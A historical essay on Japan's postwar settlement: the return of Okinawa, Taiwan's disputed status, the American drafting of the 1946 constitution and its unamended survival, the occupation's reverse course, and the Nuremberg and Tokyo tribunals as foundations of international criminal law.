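The United States controlled Okinawa as firmly as the Soviet Union controlled the Kurils, but it returned the islands to Japan on 15 May 1972. Article 3 of the treaty made the return easier because it left Japan with a recognised claim and made the United States only an administrator. Only Japan and the United States had to agree, and both had signed the treaty. Close to a million people lived on the islands, and many campaigned for reunion with Japan.

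More important, the United States could return Okinawa and keep its military bases, which were what it most wanted there. Japan had allowed American bases under a separate security treaty since 1952, so those on Okinawa could stay after the return to Japanese rule. The Soviet Union had no such arrangement with Japan and could not expect one. Most of the land in Japan that American forces use exclusively is still in Okinawa, and the bases still cause conflict between the prefecture and Tokyo.

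The agreement also created a new ambiguity over the Senkakus. The United States had administered them as part of the Ryukyus and handed them over with Okinawa, but it took no position on who owned them. Hara sees this as another deliberate wedge, since a dispute between Japan and China helped justify keeping the bases. President Nixon was also trying to improve relations with Beijing, which was probably reason enough not to take a side. Chinese coast guard ships now regularly patrol near the Senkakus, and Chinese state media have at times questioned Japan's title to Okinawa.

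### Taiwan's status since November 2025

Chiang's government had administered Taiwan since October 1945, and in 1952 it made its own peace with Japan. That treaty, reproduced by Exploring Chinese History, recognised that Japan had renounced the island at San Francisco but, like the San Francisco treaty, did not name a recipient. When Japan recognised Beijing in 1972, it said that it "fully understands and respects" China's position that Taiwan is part of China, but did not say that it agreed.

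On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told parliament that an emergency around Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival (Jiji Press' *Taiwan Remarks Merely Response to Question*). Under Japanese law, such a threat can justify military action. According to a reporter at a later Japanese Foreign Ministry press conference, when she was asked about the remark on 26 November, she said that under the San Francisco treaty Japan had renounced all its rights, and that it was "not in a position to recognize Taiwan's legal status".

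China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that anything in the treaty about sovereignty over Taiwan was "illegal and null and void", because the signatories had made a separate peace without China. Beijing had made a similar argument before the conference, in a December 1950 statement that refused to consider a draft by any one government alone (Marxists Internet Archive, 1951).

China bases its claim to Taiwan on the terms of Japan's surrender in 1945 rather than on the 1951 treaty. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the Allies had said that Taiwan would return to China. The Potsdam Proclamation repeated those terms, and when Japan surrendered, it promised to carry them out. This is a serious argument, particularly since the Allies let Chinese forces take over the island that autumn. Its weakness is that wartime declarations normally need a peace treaty to transfer territory, and China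 rejects the only general peace treaty with Japan.

Some people in Taiwan use the same omission to argue the opposite. Yao Chia-wen, an adviser to Taiwan's president, said in September 2026 that the treaty had ended Japan's rule without giving the island to any state, so sovereignty belonged to the people of Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *サンフランシスコ平和条約調印75年 総統府顧問「台湾の主権は台湾の人々に属する」*, 2026). Two days later, on the eve of the treaty's 75th anniversary, *Happy 75th Birthday, Taiwan!* (Tkacik, 2026) treated the signing as "sort of" the island's birthday.

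Takaichi said in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that Japan's position had not changed since 1972. Global Times' *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous ‘survival-threatening situation’ remarks* (2026) criticized her for still refusing to withdraw her original remark. The remark is compatible with Japan's 1972 position because Japan did not formally accept China's claim to Taiwan that year. But the legal argument has little effect on who governs Taiwan. Beijing has never controlled the island, and the risk of a war with Taiwan and the United States has kept it from taking control.

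## Occupied Japan: the constitution that stayed and the reforms that were undone

The peace treaty that left the status of Taiwan and the Kurils undecided also ended the occupation of Japan, on 28 April 1952. For more than six years, General MacArthur's headquarters had been able to order almost any change in Japanese law. After that, the Japanese government could repeal any reform it disliked. It kept the constitution, the women's vote and the land reform but dropped several others. The Americans had already abandoned some reforms themselves. One authority made all these changes in one country within a few years, so their fates are easier to compare than those of the UN Charter and the Korean border.

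### Nine days in February 1946

On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* published a leaked draft revision of Japan's 1889 constitution and criticised it as too conservative. The draft came from a government committee chaired by Joji Matsumoto, a cabinet minister. Courtney Whitney, head of the Government Section at MacArthur's headquarters, soon heard that the cabinet's plan even provided for an army and navy, and he informed MacArthur (Whitney, 1946, *Check Sheet, Government Section to Commander-in-Chief*).

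Whitney used the leak to argue that MacArthur should act at once. According to the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*, he reasoned that MacArthur was free to change the constitution as long as the Far Eastern Commission had no policy on it. The commission would begin work on 26 February, which left just over three weeks.

On 3 February MacArthur gave Whitney three points, recorded in the National Diet Library's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"*. The emperor would remain, but with only the powers the constitution gave him. Japan would renounce war, "even for preserving its own security", and have no armed forces. The feudal system, including the peerage, would end.

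About two dozen officers and civilians started writing the next day under Colonel Charles Kades, a lawyer who had worked in Roosevelt's administration. Eight committees drafted the chapters, and a steering committee under Kades edited them into 92 articles by 12 February. Several of the drafters were lawyers, but none specialized in constitutional law.

In their nine days, the drafters could draw on about two months of earlier American work, though most of them had taken no part in it. Milo Rowell, an Army lawyer on the steering committee, had finished a study of the 1889 constitution in December, printed as the National Diet Library's *Report of preliminary studies and recommendations of Japanese Constitution*. He had also reviewed a draft by a private Japanese group, the Constitution Investigation Association. Washington had sent MacArthur a paper on constitutional reform in January.

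Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, met Whitney on 13 February expecting to discuss Matsumoto's draft. According to the American account, the National Diet Library's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946* (1946), Whitney rejected it, handed over the American one and waited in the garden while they read. He told Yoshida's aide that he was "enjoying the warmth of atomic energy". He then told the ministers that accepting the draft would make the emperor "practically unassailable", at a time when some Allied governments wanted to investigate him as a war criminal. He also said that MacArthur would put the draft to the public himself if the cabinet refused, and that this was the conservatives' last chance to stay in power. Matsumoto's record does not differ in any important way, according to the National Diet Library's *Records of the Meeting when GHQ Draft was Presented to Japanese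 Government*.

### The March translation session and the Diet

Matsumoto won one lasting concession. He asked why the draft gave the Diet, Japan's parliament, only one house, and said a second would make policy more stable. Whitney agreed to consider a second house because it did not affect the draft's basic principles, and the final constitution included an elected upper house, the House of Councillors.

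Japanese officials finished their own version of the American draft on 2 March, and Matsumoto took it to MacArthur's headquarters on the morning of 4 March. The Americans wanted a final text immediately. Matsumoto left after an argument with Kades, so Tatsuo Sato, an official from the Bureau of Legislation, went through the articles with the Americans until the following afternoon. The government published an outline of the draft as its own work on 6 March.

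The announcement surprised Washington and angered the Far Eastern Commission. Australia's representative, Frederic Eggleston, wanted the commission to approve any constitution before it was promulgated, and to tell the Japanese public that the Allies might accept other proposals, according to *Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1946). The commission also asked MacArthur to postpone the 10 April general election so that voters could consider the draft, but he refused. Because MacArthur had acted before the commission could set a policy, it could only ask for changes.

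In July 1946 the Far Eastern Commission adopted principles that included popular sovereignty and universal suffrage, and MacArthur's staff had the Japanese government revise the draft constitution to match, as the National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* recounts. The lower house passed the revised bill on 24 August by 421 votes to 8.

Fukui (1968) finds in *Twenty Years of Revisionism* that the Americans initiated most of the substantial changes made to the draft constitution in the Diet. Diet members added only some qualifying words in Article 9 and several provisions in the chapter on rights, including a right to a minimum standard of living. The occupation had also barred from public life many wartime politicians, who would probably have objected most loudly.

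### Articles 9 and 24

MacArthur's ban on war even in self-defence lasted only a few days. The National Diet Library's *Original drafts of committee reports* already omit it and renounce force only as a way of settling disputes with other countries. Kades later said he had removed the phrase because he thought every country had a right to defend itself.

In the Diet, a committee under Hitoshi Ashida loosened the clause further by adding the words "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" before the second paragraph's ban on armed forces. Because the preceding paragraph is about international disputes, Ashida later argued that Japan could have forces for self-defence. The Far Eastern Commission noticed this possibility at the time and asked for another clause requiring all ministers to be civilians, which would have made little sense if Japan could never have soldiers.

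Nobody has settled who first proposed the renunciation of war. MacArthur later credited the prime minister, Kijuro Shidehara. *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* points to a letter from the diplomat Toshio Shiratori that reached MacArthur's headquarters by 20 January, but no one knows who read it there.

Article 24, on marriage and the family, owes much to Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo and was one of three people who signed the committee draft on civil rights. The draft based marriage on "mutual consent instead of parental coercion" and on the equality of the sexes. It also required the Diet to help expectant and nursing mothers and to protect the rights of illegitimate children. The steering committee cut most of these social provisions because it thought they belonged in ordinary laws. Sirota recalled that the Japanese negotiators objected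 to the marriage clause during the overnight session in March, and gave way when Kades told them she had her heart set on it.

In 1947 the Diet rewrote the Civil Code to fit Article 24. The new code abolished the legal powers of the head of the household, who had been able to withhold consent to relatives' marriages, and gave daughters equal inheritance rights. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 and 2021 that the law requiring married couples to share a surname did not violate Article 24.

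Some evidence suggests that attitudes changed more in public life than at home. In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Japanese books and magazines for each year of the twentieth century and measured how closely words were associated with women and with men. Words about work and politics had been losing their female associations before the war and began to gain them around 1945. Words about the home showed no significant change. The timing fits the reforms, but the method cannot separate their effect from those of the war and the economic growth that followed.

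### Whether the constitution was imposed

Japanese conservatives have complained since the early 1950s that foreigners imposed the constitution. They have a strong case that it was imposed on the cabinet. The Americans wrote the text in secret, threatened to bypass the ministers and controlled the country while the Diet debated the draft.

In *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution*, the legal scholar David Law accepts that the government could not reject the main principles, but argues that the Americans gave the public more of what it wanted than the cabinet had offered. The cabinet's leaked draft had been unpopular, and polls showed support for a symbolic emperor, a stronger Diet and better protection of individual rights.

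Parts of the American draft also had Japanese precedents. The Constitution Investigation Association proposed popular sovereignty, a ceremonial emperor and a ban on discrimination by sex. Rowell called its provisions "democratic and acceptable" in the National Diet Library's *Memorandum for Chief of Staff* (1946), but listed many rights of accused people that he thought were missing. The association did not propose renouncing war, but it did want a new constitution within ten years, which Rowell counted among the liberal features of the association's draft. If the Americans had adopted that provision, Japan would have had to write another constitution by the mid-1950s, when politicians who wanted to replace the American one were at their strongest.

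The best-known evidence of public support is a *Mainichi* poll of May 1946, in which 85 per cent favoured the new role for the emperor and 70 per cent thought the renunciation of war was necessary. But *Constitutional stability in Japan not due to popular approval* (2019) notes that only 13 per cent of the 2,000 respondents were women and 6 per cent were farmers, while 39 per cent were university graduates. The poll is therefore weak evidence of what most Japanese people thought.

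The government had an early opportunity to change the constitution. In October 1946 the Far Eastern Commission decided that the Diet should review it between one and two years after it took effect. MacArthur passed this on to Yoshida, by then prime minister, in January 1947. Yoshida replied in one sentence that he had noted the contents, according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*. The Diet proposed no amendments. Law adds that Yoshida's government turned down a referendum on the constitution because it believed the public opposed any revision.

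The fact that Japan did not revise the constitution under occupation is weak evidence that the public consented to it. The fact that Japan has not revised it since the occupation ended in 1952 is better evidence, because voters could have elected enough supporters of revision to change it. The Americans imposed the text on the cabinet, but it is much less clear that most of the public was unwilling to accept it.

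### Article 96 and eighty years without an amendment

Under Article 96, two-thirds of all members of each house must vote for an amendment, and a majority of voters must then approve it in a referendum. Rowell had recommended the popular vote in January 1946. The Americans' early draft was stricter, requiring approval by three-quarters of a single-house Diet and, for one chapter, by two-thirds of the voters as well.

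Two conservative parties merged in 1955 to form the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), partly to revise the constitution. But the Socialists and their allies won more than a third of the upper house in 1956, enough to block any amendment. The LDP governed for decades afterwards without being able to amend the constitution.

Article 96 only partly explains why the constitution has not been amended. After the 2016 upper-house election, parties open to revision held two-thirds of both houses under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, but they did not agree on a proposal. Other countries with similarly strict rules, including Australia, South Korea and the United States, have amended their constitutions. Japan's 1889 constitution had a different amendment rule, but it also went unamended, as Rowell noticed in 1945, until the Americans replaced it.

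Japan also needs amendments less often than many countries because its constitution leaves more to ordinary law. Inoue's *Beyond Article 9* puts the English translation at about 5,000 words, the fifth shortest of 190 constitutions. Germany's is more than five times as long, and Germany had amended it 60 times by 2017. In 1994 the Diet passed a law replacing the lower house's voting system, a change that would have required a constitutional amendment in some other countries.

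Scholars disagree about whether most Japanese people have ever wanted to amend the constitution. Law sees no reliable sign that they have, while *Constitutional stability in Japan not due to popular approval* claims that they always have. They are partly describing answers to different questions. Pollsters have usually asked whether the constitution needs revision without naming a change, so people who want very different changes can all say yes. Law found that when pollsters asked about Article 9, only a quarter to a third of respondents favoured revising it.

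Supporters of revision also hindered one another. Fukui distinguishes people who wanted technical improvements or a clear legal basis for armed forces from those who wanted to rewrite the whole constitution because foreigners had written it. In the 1950s the campaign for a complete rewrite absorbed the narrower proposals, so people who might have accepted a modest amendment opposed every proposal.

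### The security treaty and the growth of the armed forces

In July 1950, as American troops left Japan for Korea, MacArthur told the government to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, but he did not ask it to amend Article 9. The reserve became the Safety Force in 1952 and the Self-Defense Forces in 1954, with an army, a navy and an air force.

Japanese governments justified this by reasoning that the constitution also protects the people's lives and their right to live in peace, so Article 9 could not require Japan to let itself be destroyed. They concluded that the "war potential" it forbids means anything beyond the minimum needed for self-defence. Most constitutional scholars disagreed, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to overrule the government on the subject.

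In a 1950 poll that Fukui cites, 54 per cent supported rearmament for Japan's own defence and 28 per cent opposed it. By 1964 support had reached 76 per cent, but there was still no strong demand to revise Article 9. Many voters seem to have wanted the forces for protection and the article to limit their use.

Japan signed a security treaty with the United States on the same day as the peace treaty. It let American forces stay in Japan and, if the Japanese government asked, help put down large-scale riots, but it did not clearly oblige them to defend the country. The 1960 treaty that replaced it committed both countries to respond to an attack on territory under Japanese administration and dropped the provision on riots. Protests against the new treaty forced the prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, to resign. Since 1970 either country has been able to end the treaty with a year's notice, but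 neither has done so.

With American protection, Japan could keep its own forces small. Dulles wanted a much larger Japanese army, but Yoshida resisted by citing Article 9, which the United States had written less than five years earlier.

The largest change to the official interpretation came in 2014. For decades the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on constitutional questions, had held that Japan could not fight to defend another country. Abe appointed a diplomat to head the bureau, which then changed its opinion, as the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect describes. On 1 July 2014 the cabinet decided that Japan could use force after an attack on a closely related country, but only if the attack threatened Japan's survival, no other response was adequate, and Japan used the minimum force necessary. In 2015 the Diet passed laws to implement the decision. Takaichi was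 referring to these rules when she spoke about Taiwan in November 2025.

Critics called the decision, with good reason, an amendment without a referendum. In a later poll, about half of respondents thought Abe's reinterpretation was unconstitutional, but most did not want to repeal the laws based on it. The article still limits the government, which has had to defend each expansion as self-defence and does not claim a general right to fight alongside its allies.

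### The amendment effort in December 2026

Sakaiya (2026) notes in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* that the LDP won two-thirds of the lower house on its own in the February 2026 election. But support for Takaichi and her party has not produced matching support for revising the constitution. The LDP and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, do not even have a majority in the House of Councillors, which exists because of Matsumoto's objection in 1946.

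Japan Today reports that the two parties also disagree about Article 9. The LDP would keep the article's current wording and add another that mentions the Self-Defense Forces. The Japan Innovation Party would delete the paragraph that bans war potential and establish a national defence force. The government already treats the Self-Defense Forces as constitutional, so the LDP's version would change the law less and might therefore be easier to pass.

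The parties have made more progress on an emergency clause, which could extend lawmakers' terms or let the cabinet issue decrees during a disaster or an attack. A lower-house panel first discussed an outline on 14 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House Panel Discusses Emergency Clause Draft Outline*. The LDP has not yet set up a committee to draft the article, despite pressure from its partner.

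On 4 November an LDP member of the upper house called it "extremely abnormal" that the public had never been asked to vote on an amendment, while a Communist member said revision was not a public priority (Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026)). 유's *다카이치 개헌 드라이브 난항* (2026) reports that the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* judged that an early proposal was becoming more difficult. The LDP has moved its next convention forward to February 2027, and Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by then. By early December neither house had voted on a proposal.

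### The reverse course from 1947

As the constitution was taking effect, officials in Washington came to care less about reforming Japan than about making it a stable ally. The occupation was expensive, Japan's economy was weak, and the Communists were winning the civil war in China. Historians call the resulting change in policy the "reverse course". An early sign came when MacArthur banned a general strike planned for 1 February 1947.

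George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, visited Japan in March 1948 and recommended a change in occupation policy. In October President Truman approved the National Security Council paper NSC 13/2, which ranked economic recovery second only to American security among the occupation's aims. It called for a stronger police force and a gentler purge of wartime leaders, and advised MacArthur not to press Japan for further reform laws.

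The occupation cut back its program of company break-ups more than any other reform. It had already dissolved the holding companies through which a few families, such as the Mitsui and Iwasaki, controlled much of Japanese industry. Under a law of December 1947, officials designated 325 large companies for possible division. American businessmen and members of Congress objected that this would delay recovery and leave American taxpayers supporting Japan. A review board sent from the United States helped clear most of the companies, and only eleven were split up. Many of the old groups later re-formed around their banks, though the founding families did not regain control.

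The occupation had also removed or barred about 200,000 people from public positions because of their wartime roles, but it let most of them return by 1952. In the lower-house election that October, formerly purged politicians won 139 seats, including a third of those held by the governing Liberals. Ichiro Hatoyama, whom the purge had kept from becoming prime minister in 1946, took the office in 1954. He and other formerly purged politicians led the campaign to rewrite the constitution.

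As wartime leaders returned, MacArthur's headquarters, the Japanese government and private employers removed more than 20,000 suspected Communists and sympathisers from jobs in government offices, newspapers, schools and factories in the "red purge" of 1949–50. Many of them had benefited from the freedom to organise that the Americans introduced in 1945.

### Why some reforms survived

Land reform was the most important economic change to last. Before it, tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's cultivated land. Under a law of October 1946, the government bought all the land of absentee landlords and most of what resident landlords rented out beyond about one hectare, then sold it to the tenants. It paid fixed prices during very high inflation, so the landlords received little in real terms. By 1950 only about a tenth of farmland was still rented.

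| Reform | Main beneficiaries in Japan | Legal protection | American position after 1948 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | Women, about half the electorate | Ordinary law in 1945, constitution from 1947 | No objection | Kept |
| Equality in marriage | Wives, daughters and younger sons | Constitution and Civil Code | No objection | Kept |
| Land reform | Former tenants | Ordinary law | Supportive | Kept |
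| Article 9 | Voters who feared another war | Constitution | Wanted Japan to rearm | Wording kept, meaning narrowed |
| End of family holding companies | Managers who replaced the families | Ordinary law and occupation orders | Accepted | Families never regained control; holding companies legal again from 1997 |
| Break-up of large companies | Smaller competitors | Ordinary law | Opposed | Almost entirely dropped |
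| Right of public employees to strike | Public-sector unions | General guarantee in the constitution | Opposed | Banned in 1948 |
| Purge of wartime leaders | The people who replaced them | Occupation orders | Wanted it relaxed | Ended by 1952 |
| Local control of police | Towns and cities | Ordinary law | Wanted stronger policing | Prefectures took over in 1954 |
| Elected school boards | Local voters and the teachers' union | Ordinary law | Little interest | Appointed members from 1956 |

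Legal entrenchment is a poor predictor of which reforms lasted. Land reform lasted under an ordinary law. Public employees lost the right to strike even though Article 28 of the constitution guarantees workers the right to act collectively, and the Supreme Court later upheld the ban. Entrenchment mattered most for Article 9, though it protected the article's wording better than its original meaning. Conservatives would probably have rewritten the article in the 1950s if a simple majority had been enough.

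American interest explains the reversals of 1948 to 1950, when Washington could still give orders, but it explains less of what happened after 1952. Japanese conservatives wanted to abolish elected school boards, while the United States had no strong wish to do so. Article 9 stayed even though the United States wanted Japan to rearm and Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo in 1953 that disarming the country had been a mistake.

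Whether a reform had domestic beneficiaries is a better guide to whether it lasted, provided that the governing party needed their votes. The LDP depended on farmers and could not win without women, so it had little reason to reverse land reform or women's suffrage. Teachers and public employees were also numerous and well organised, but their unions supported the Socialists, so conservative governments lost little by defeating them. This can only be a rough pattern, because there are just ten reforms to compare and no exact way to measure how much each group mattered.

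How far a reform had gone by 1948 probably also affected whether it lasted. The government had already bought most of the land it would redistribute, so reversing the land reform would have meant taking farms from millions of new owners. Most of the 325 designated companies were still intact, so the Americans could keep them whole by halting the breakups.

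## The Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals as foundations of international criminal law

The tribunals that tried German and Japanese leaders at Nuremberg and Tokyo each finished within three years of opening, but the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague still applies much of the law in their charters. The four governments that wrote the Nuremberg Charter had agreed to it for only one year, after which any of them could leave on a month's notice. At Bretton Woods, by contrast, the institutions survived after the exchange-rate rules failed.

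### How the Allies settled on a trial

In 1943 the Allies promised to hold German leaders responsible for their crimes, but did not say whether they would put them on trial. According to *A World of Peace and Justice Under the Rule of Law*, Churchill and his Lord Chancellor, John Simon, wanted governments to decide the leaders' fate without a court. According to the Truman Library, US Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau proposed in August 1944 shooting many of them on capture.

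The Soviet Union called for an international tribunal in October 1942. Hirsch's *The Soviets at Nuremberg* finds that Soviet leaders took the defendants' guilt for granted and wanted a trial that would educate the public, like the Moscow show trials of 1936–38. Several of the Soviet judges and prosecutors at Nuremberg had worked on those trials.

In September 1944, Colonel Murray Bernays of the US War Department proposed treating the Nazi regime as a criminal conspiracy. There were far too many suspects to prove each one's part in particular killings, but under American and British law, a person who joins a criminal plan can be guilty of what the others do to carry it out. Under the American plan, the court would also declare organisations such as the SS criminal, so that prosecutors would not have to prove this again in later trials of their members.

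### Six weeks in London

American, British, French and Soviet lawyers met in London from 26 June to 8 August 1945 to write the Nuremberg tribunal's charter. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice who led the American delegation and later the American prosecution, published the minutes in *Report of Robert H. Jackson* (1949).

The delegates disagreed about how a trial should work. In the Soviet system the judges did most of the investigating, while in the American and British systems two sides argued before a neutral court. The delegates often combined the systems. American and British law let defendants testify under oath, and French and Soviet law let them make a final statement without cross-examination, so the charter allowed both. The delegates dropped the strict rules of evidence that protect juries, because there would be no jury.

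By 2 August Jackson feared that the negotiators were also combining the delays of both legal systems. He asked whether the Allies should abandon a formal trial and make a political decision instead. The negotiators settled almost all the remaining issues that day.

The hardest dispute was over whose acts could be crimes. The Soviet draft covered only aggression by the European Axis powers. Jackson was willing to let the conference fail rather than accept this, and told the others, "If it is a good rule of law, it should bind us all". The Soviet delegates gave way at the last meeting. The charter limited the court to Axis defendants but described their crimes in general terms, so later courts could apply the same definitions to other countries. The delegates never agreed on a definition of aggression.

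### Trainin, Lauterpacht and the names of the crimes

The charter listed crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity. War crimes were already well established in law, but the other two were largely new.

Aron Trainin, a Soviet law professor, complained in 1937 that international law punished hunting rabbits more severely than organising a war. In a 1944 book he argued that Germany's leaders should stand trial for "crimes against peace", chiefly for starting the war. Bohuslav Ečer, a Czechoslovak lawyer in London, reported on the book to an Allied war crimes commission that October, according to Just Security's *How the Soviet Union Helped Establish the Crime of Aggressive War*. By January 1945 Bernays was citing it in a memorandum for the White House.

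Trainin was probably not the only source of the idea that aggressive war should be a crime. The Truman Library credits William Chanler, a friend of the US Secretary of War, with proposing it. Jackson's draft of 31 July called the offence "the crime of war", but on 2 August the new Lord Chancellor, William Jowitt, pointed out that Trainin's book called it a crime against peace, and the conference adopted that term.

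The evidence about the origin of the term "crimes against humanity" is less direct. On 29 July Jackson visited Hersch Lauterpacht, a professor of international law, in Cambridge. The drafts in Ferencz's *Defining International Aggression* show that the American text of 30 July still referred to "atrocities against civilian populations", while the text of 31 July used the heading "crimes against humanity". Jackson told the conference that an eminent scholar had suggested using headings, and most historians think he meant Lauterpacht.

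Britain, France and Russia had used the phrase "crimes against humanity" in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians, so Lauterpacht did not invent it. *Defining Crimes Against Humanity* (von Lingen, 2014) finds that exiled lawyers, including Ečer, had discussed it in London since 1944, and suggests that Lauterpacht summed up their debates for someone they could not easily reach. In Völkerrechtsblog's *A matter of evolution, not invention* (2020), the lawyer Philippe Sands also describes Lauterpacht and Jackson as conduits for the idea.

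### Why crimes against humanity needed a war

The Nazi government had persecuted and killed Germans as well as foreigners, and the existing law of war did not cover a state's treatment of its own citizens. The delegates wanted to punish these crimes without giving foreign courts a general right to judge how governments treated their people. Jackson said the Allies could intervene only because the persecution was part of the plan for an illegal war. He admitted that minorities were sometimes "unfairly treated" in the United States. Without the link to war, another court might have used the same law against American racial segregation or Soviet labour camps.

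Prosecutors had to connect crimes against humanity to another crime in the Nuremberg Charter, which also made it harder to object that the charge was new. The English text of August 1945 used a semicolon to separate murder and similar acts from persecution. On that reading, only persecution needed the connection. The Russian text had a comma instead, which extended the requirement to murder and similar acts. In October, the four governments declared the comma correct.

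With the semicolon, for example, prosecutors could have charged the killing of Jews in Germany in the pogrom of November 1938 as murder of civilians before the war, but with the comma they also had to connect it to aggression or war crimes. The judges found no proven connection for anything before September 1939, so they left the prewar persecution unpunished, as the National WWII Museum's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Development of International Law* explains.

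### Tokyo and the two sets of verdicts

General MacArthur issued the Tokyo tribunal's charter by proclamation on 19 January 1946, two weeks before he ordered a draft constitution for Japan. American prosecutors had written the charter, taking its three categories of crime from the Nuremberg Charter with few changes. MacArthur appointed the judges from names the Allies put forward, and could reduce the sentences. Under the Nuremberg Charter, being a head of state was no defence. The Tokyo charter did not mention heads of state, and the prosecutors did not charge the emperor, whom MacArthur wanted to keep on the throne.

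| | Nuremberg | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 4, with 4 alternates | 11 |
| Needed to convict | Three of the four judges | A majority of the judges present |
| Length | November 1945 to October 1946 | May 1946 to November 1948 |
| Defendants who received a verdict | 22 | 25 |
| Death | 12 | 7 |
| Life imprisonment | 3 | 16 |
| Shorter terms | 4 | 2 |
| Acquitted | 3 | 0 |

The Nuremberg judges sentenced twelve defendants to death, including Hermann Göring, the most senior surviving Nazi, and the foreign minister Joachim von Ribbentrop. Göring killed himself hours before his execution, and Martin Bormann, whom they tried in his absence, was already dead. Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess, the economics minister Walther Funk and Admiral Erich Raeder received life sentences. The armaments minister Albert Speer and the youth leader Baldur von Schirach got 20 years, the former foreign minister Konstantin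 von Neurath 15 and Admiral Karl Dönitz 10. The judges acquitted the banker Hjalmar Schacht, the former chancellor Franz von Papen and the broadcaster Hans Fritzsche. They read the conspiracy charge narrowly and convicted only eight defendants of it.

The Tokyo prosecutors charged 28 men, but two died during the trial and the judges found one mentally unfit for trial. The judges sentenced two former prime ministers, Hideki Tojo and Koki Hirota, and five generals to death. Mamoru Shigemitsu got the shortest sentence, seven years, and was foreign minister again by 1954. All the surviving prisoners were free by 1956.

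### Law made afterwards, and victors as judges

André Gros, a French law professor, raised the best-known objection at the London conference before the trial began. He said that aggressive war might have broken international law, but no law had made it a crime for which individuals could go to prison. He thought it "shocking" for four people to declare otherwise. Jackson answered that, for this trial, they were a codification commission.

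The Nuremberg judges answered the objection that they were punishing the defendants retroactively by noting that Germany had renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. They also held that the rule against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it would be unjust to let it protect men who must have known they were doing wrong.

The argument from the pact is incomplete because the pact set no penalty for individuals, so Gros's objection to the charge of aggression was strong. It was much weaker against the other charges, since murder was a crime everywhere and the Hague Conventions had long protected prisoners and civilians in wartime. Neither court sentenced anyone to death for aggression alone. The Nuremberg judges convicted Hess only of conspiracy and crimes against peace, and sentenced him to life in prison.

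Critics also objected that only the victors judged and only the defeated stood trial. The Nuremberg charter barred defendants from challenging the judges, and Iona Nikitchenko, who had negotiated it for the Soviet Union, became the Soviet judge. Nobody faced charges for the Soviet attacks on Poland and Finland or for the Allied bombing of cities. Soviet prosecutors accused the Germans of murdering the Polish officers at Katyn, whom the Soviet police had shot, but the judges left the accusation out of their judgment. When they sentenced Dönitz, they did not count his breaches of the rules of submarine warfare, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that his own submarines fought similarly.

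Defenders of the trial reply that it was fair to the people in the dock. The defendants had lawyers, much of the evidence came from the German government's files, and the tribunal acquitted three of them over Nikitchenko's dissent. This is a good defence of most of the verdicts, but it does not address the complaint about who escaped trial.

Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge at Tokyo, combined both objections in a dissent of more than 1,200 pages and would have acquitted every defendant. He held that aggressive war was not a crime and that victory gave the Allies no right to make it one. He rejected the claim that the defendants had taken part in a single conspiracy since 1928. Pal accepted that Japanese troops had committed atrocities, but saw no proof that the defendants had ordered them. He compared the decision to use the atomic bomb with the orders of the Nazi leaders.

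Pal's dissent at Tokyo was persuasive in rejecting the conspiracy charge, because Japan had changed governments many times in the years it covered. His argument that the defendants had not been shown to be responsible for the atrocities is weaker. The majority convicted some defendants for failing to stop crimes they knew about or should have known about, and international courts still hold commanders responsible on that basis. Japanese nationalists have often cited the dissent as proof that Japan was innocent, although Pal did not say that.

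### General law without a court

The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg Charter and judgment on 11 December 1946. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission set them out as seven principles, including individual responsibility for international crimes, no immunity for heads of state and no automatic defence for those following superior orders. The Assembly asked governments for comments but did not formally adopt the text.

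Plans for a permanent court then stalled. Governments could not agree on a definition of aggression until 1974, and in the Cold War neither side wanted a court that might try its own officials. National courts tried some suspects. Israel, for example, tried Adolf Eichmann in 1961 for organising the deportation of Jews to death camps. But no international court tried anyone between the Tokyo judgment and the 1990s.

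The endorsements mattered when the Security Council created a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. To avoid another dispute about retroactive law, the UN Secretary-General advised that the tribunal apply only rules that were beyond doubt customary law, which binds all states without a treaty. He listed the Nuremberg Charter among the sources of those rules. The Council set up a second tribunal in 1994 for the genocide in Rwanda, and the two courts convicted about 150 people.

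The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda loosened the link between crimes against humanity and war. The Yugoslav tribunal's statute still required an armed conflict, but in 1995 its appeals judges said that customary law no longer did. The Rwandan tribunal's statute had no such requirement.

### The Rome Statute and the crime of aggression

In July 1998, 120 countries voted in Rome for a permanent International Criminal Court, and seven, including the United States, voted against. The court opened in 2002 and cannot try anyone for acts before then, which removed the objection Gros raised in 1945.

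| Rule in 1945 | Rule at the ICC |
|---|---|
| Planning or waging aggressive war is a crime | Kept in similar words, but only for people who direct a state's actions, and only for manifest violations of the UN Charter |
| War crimes | Kept, with a much longer list that also covers civil wars |
| Crimes against humanity need a link to war or aggression | Link dropped; they need a widespread or systematic attack on civilians |
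| Conspiracy to wage aggressive war is a crime | Dropped; people who help a group commit a crime can still be guilty |
| A court can declare an organisation criminal | Dropped |
| High office is no defence | Kept |
| Superior orders are no defence | Kept for genocide and crimes against humanity, with a narrow exception for war crimes |
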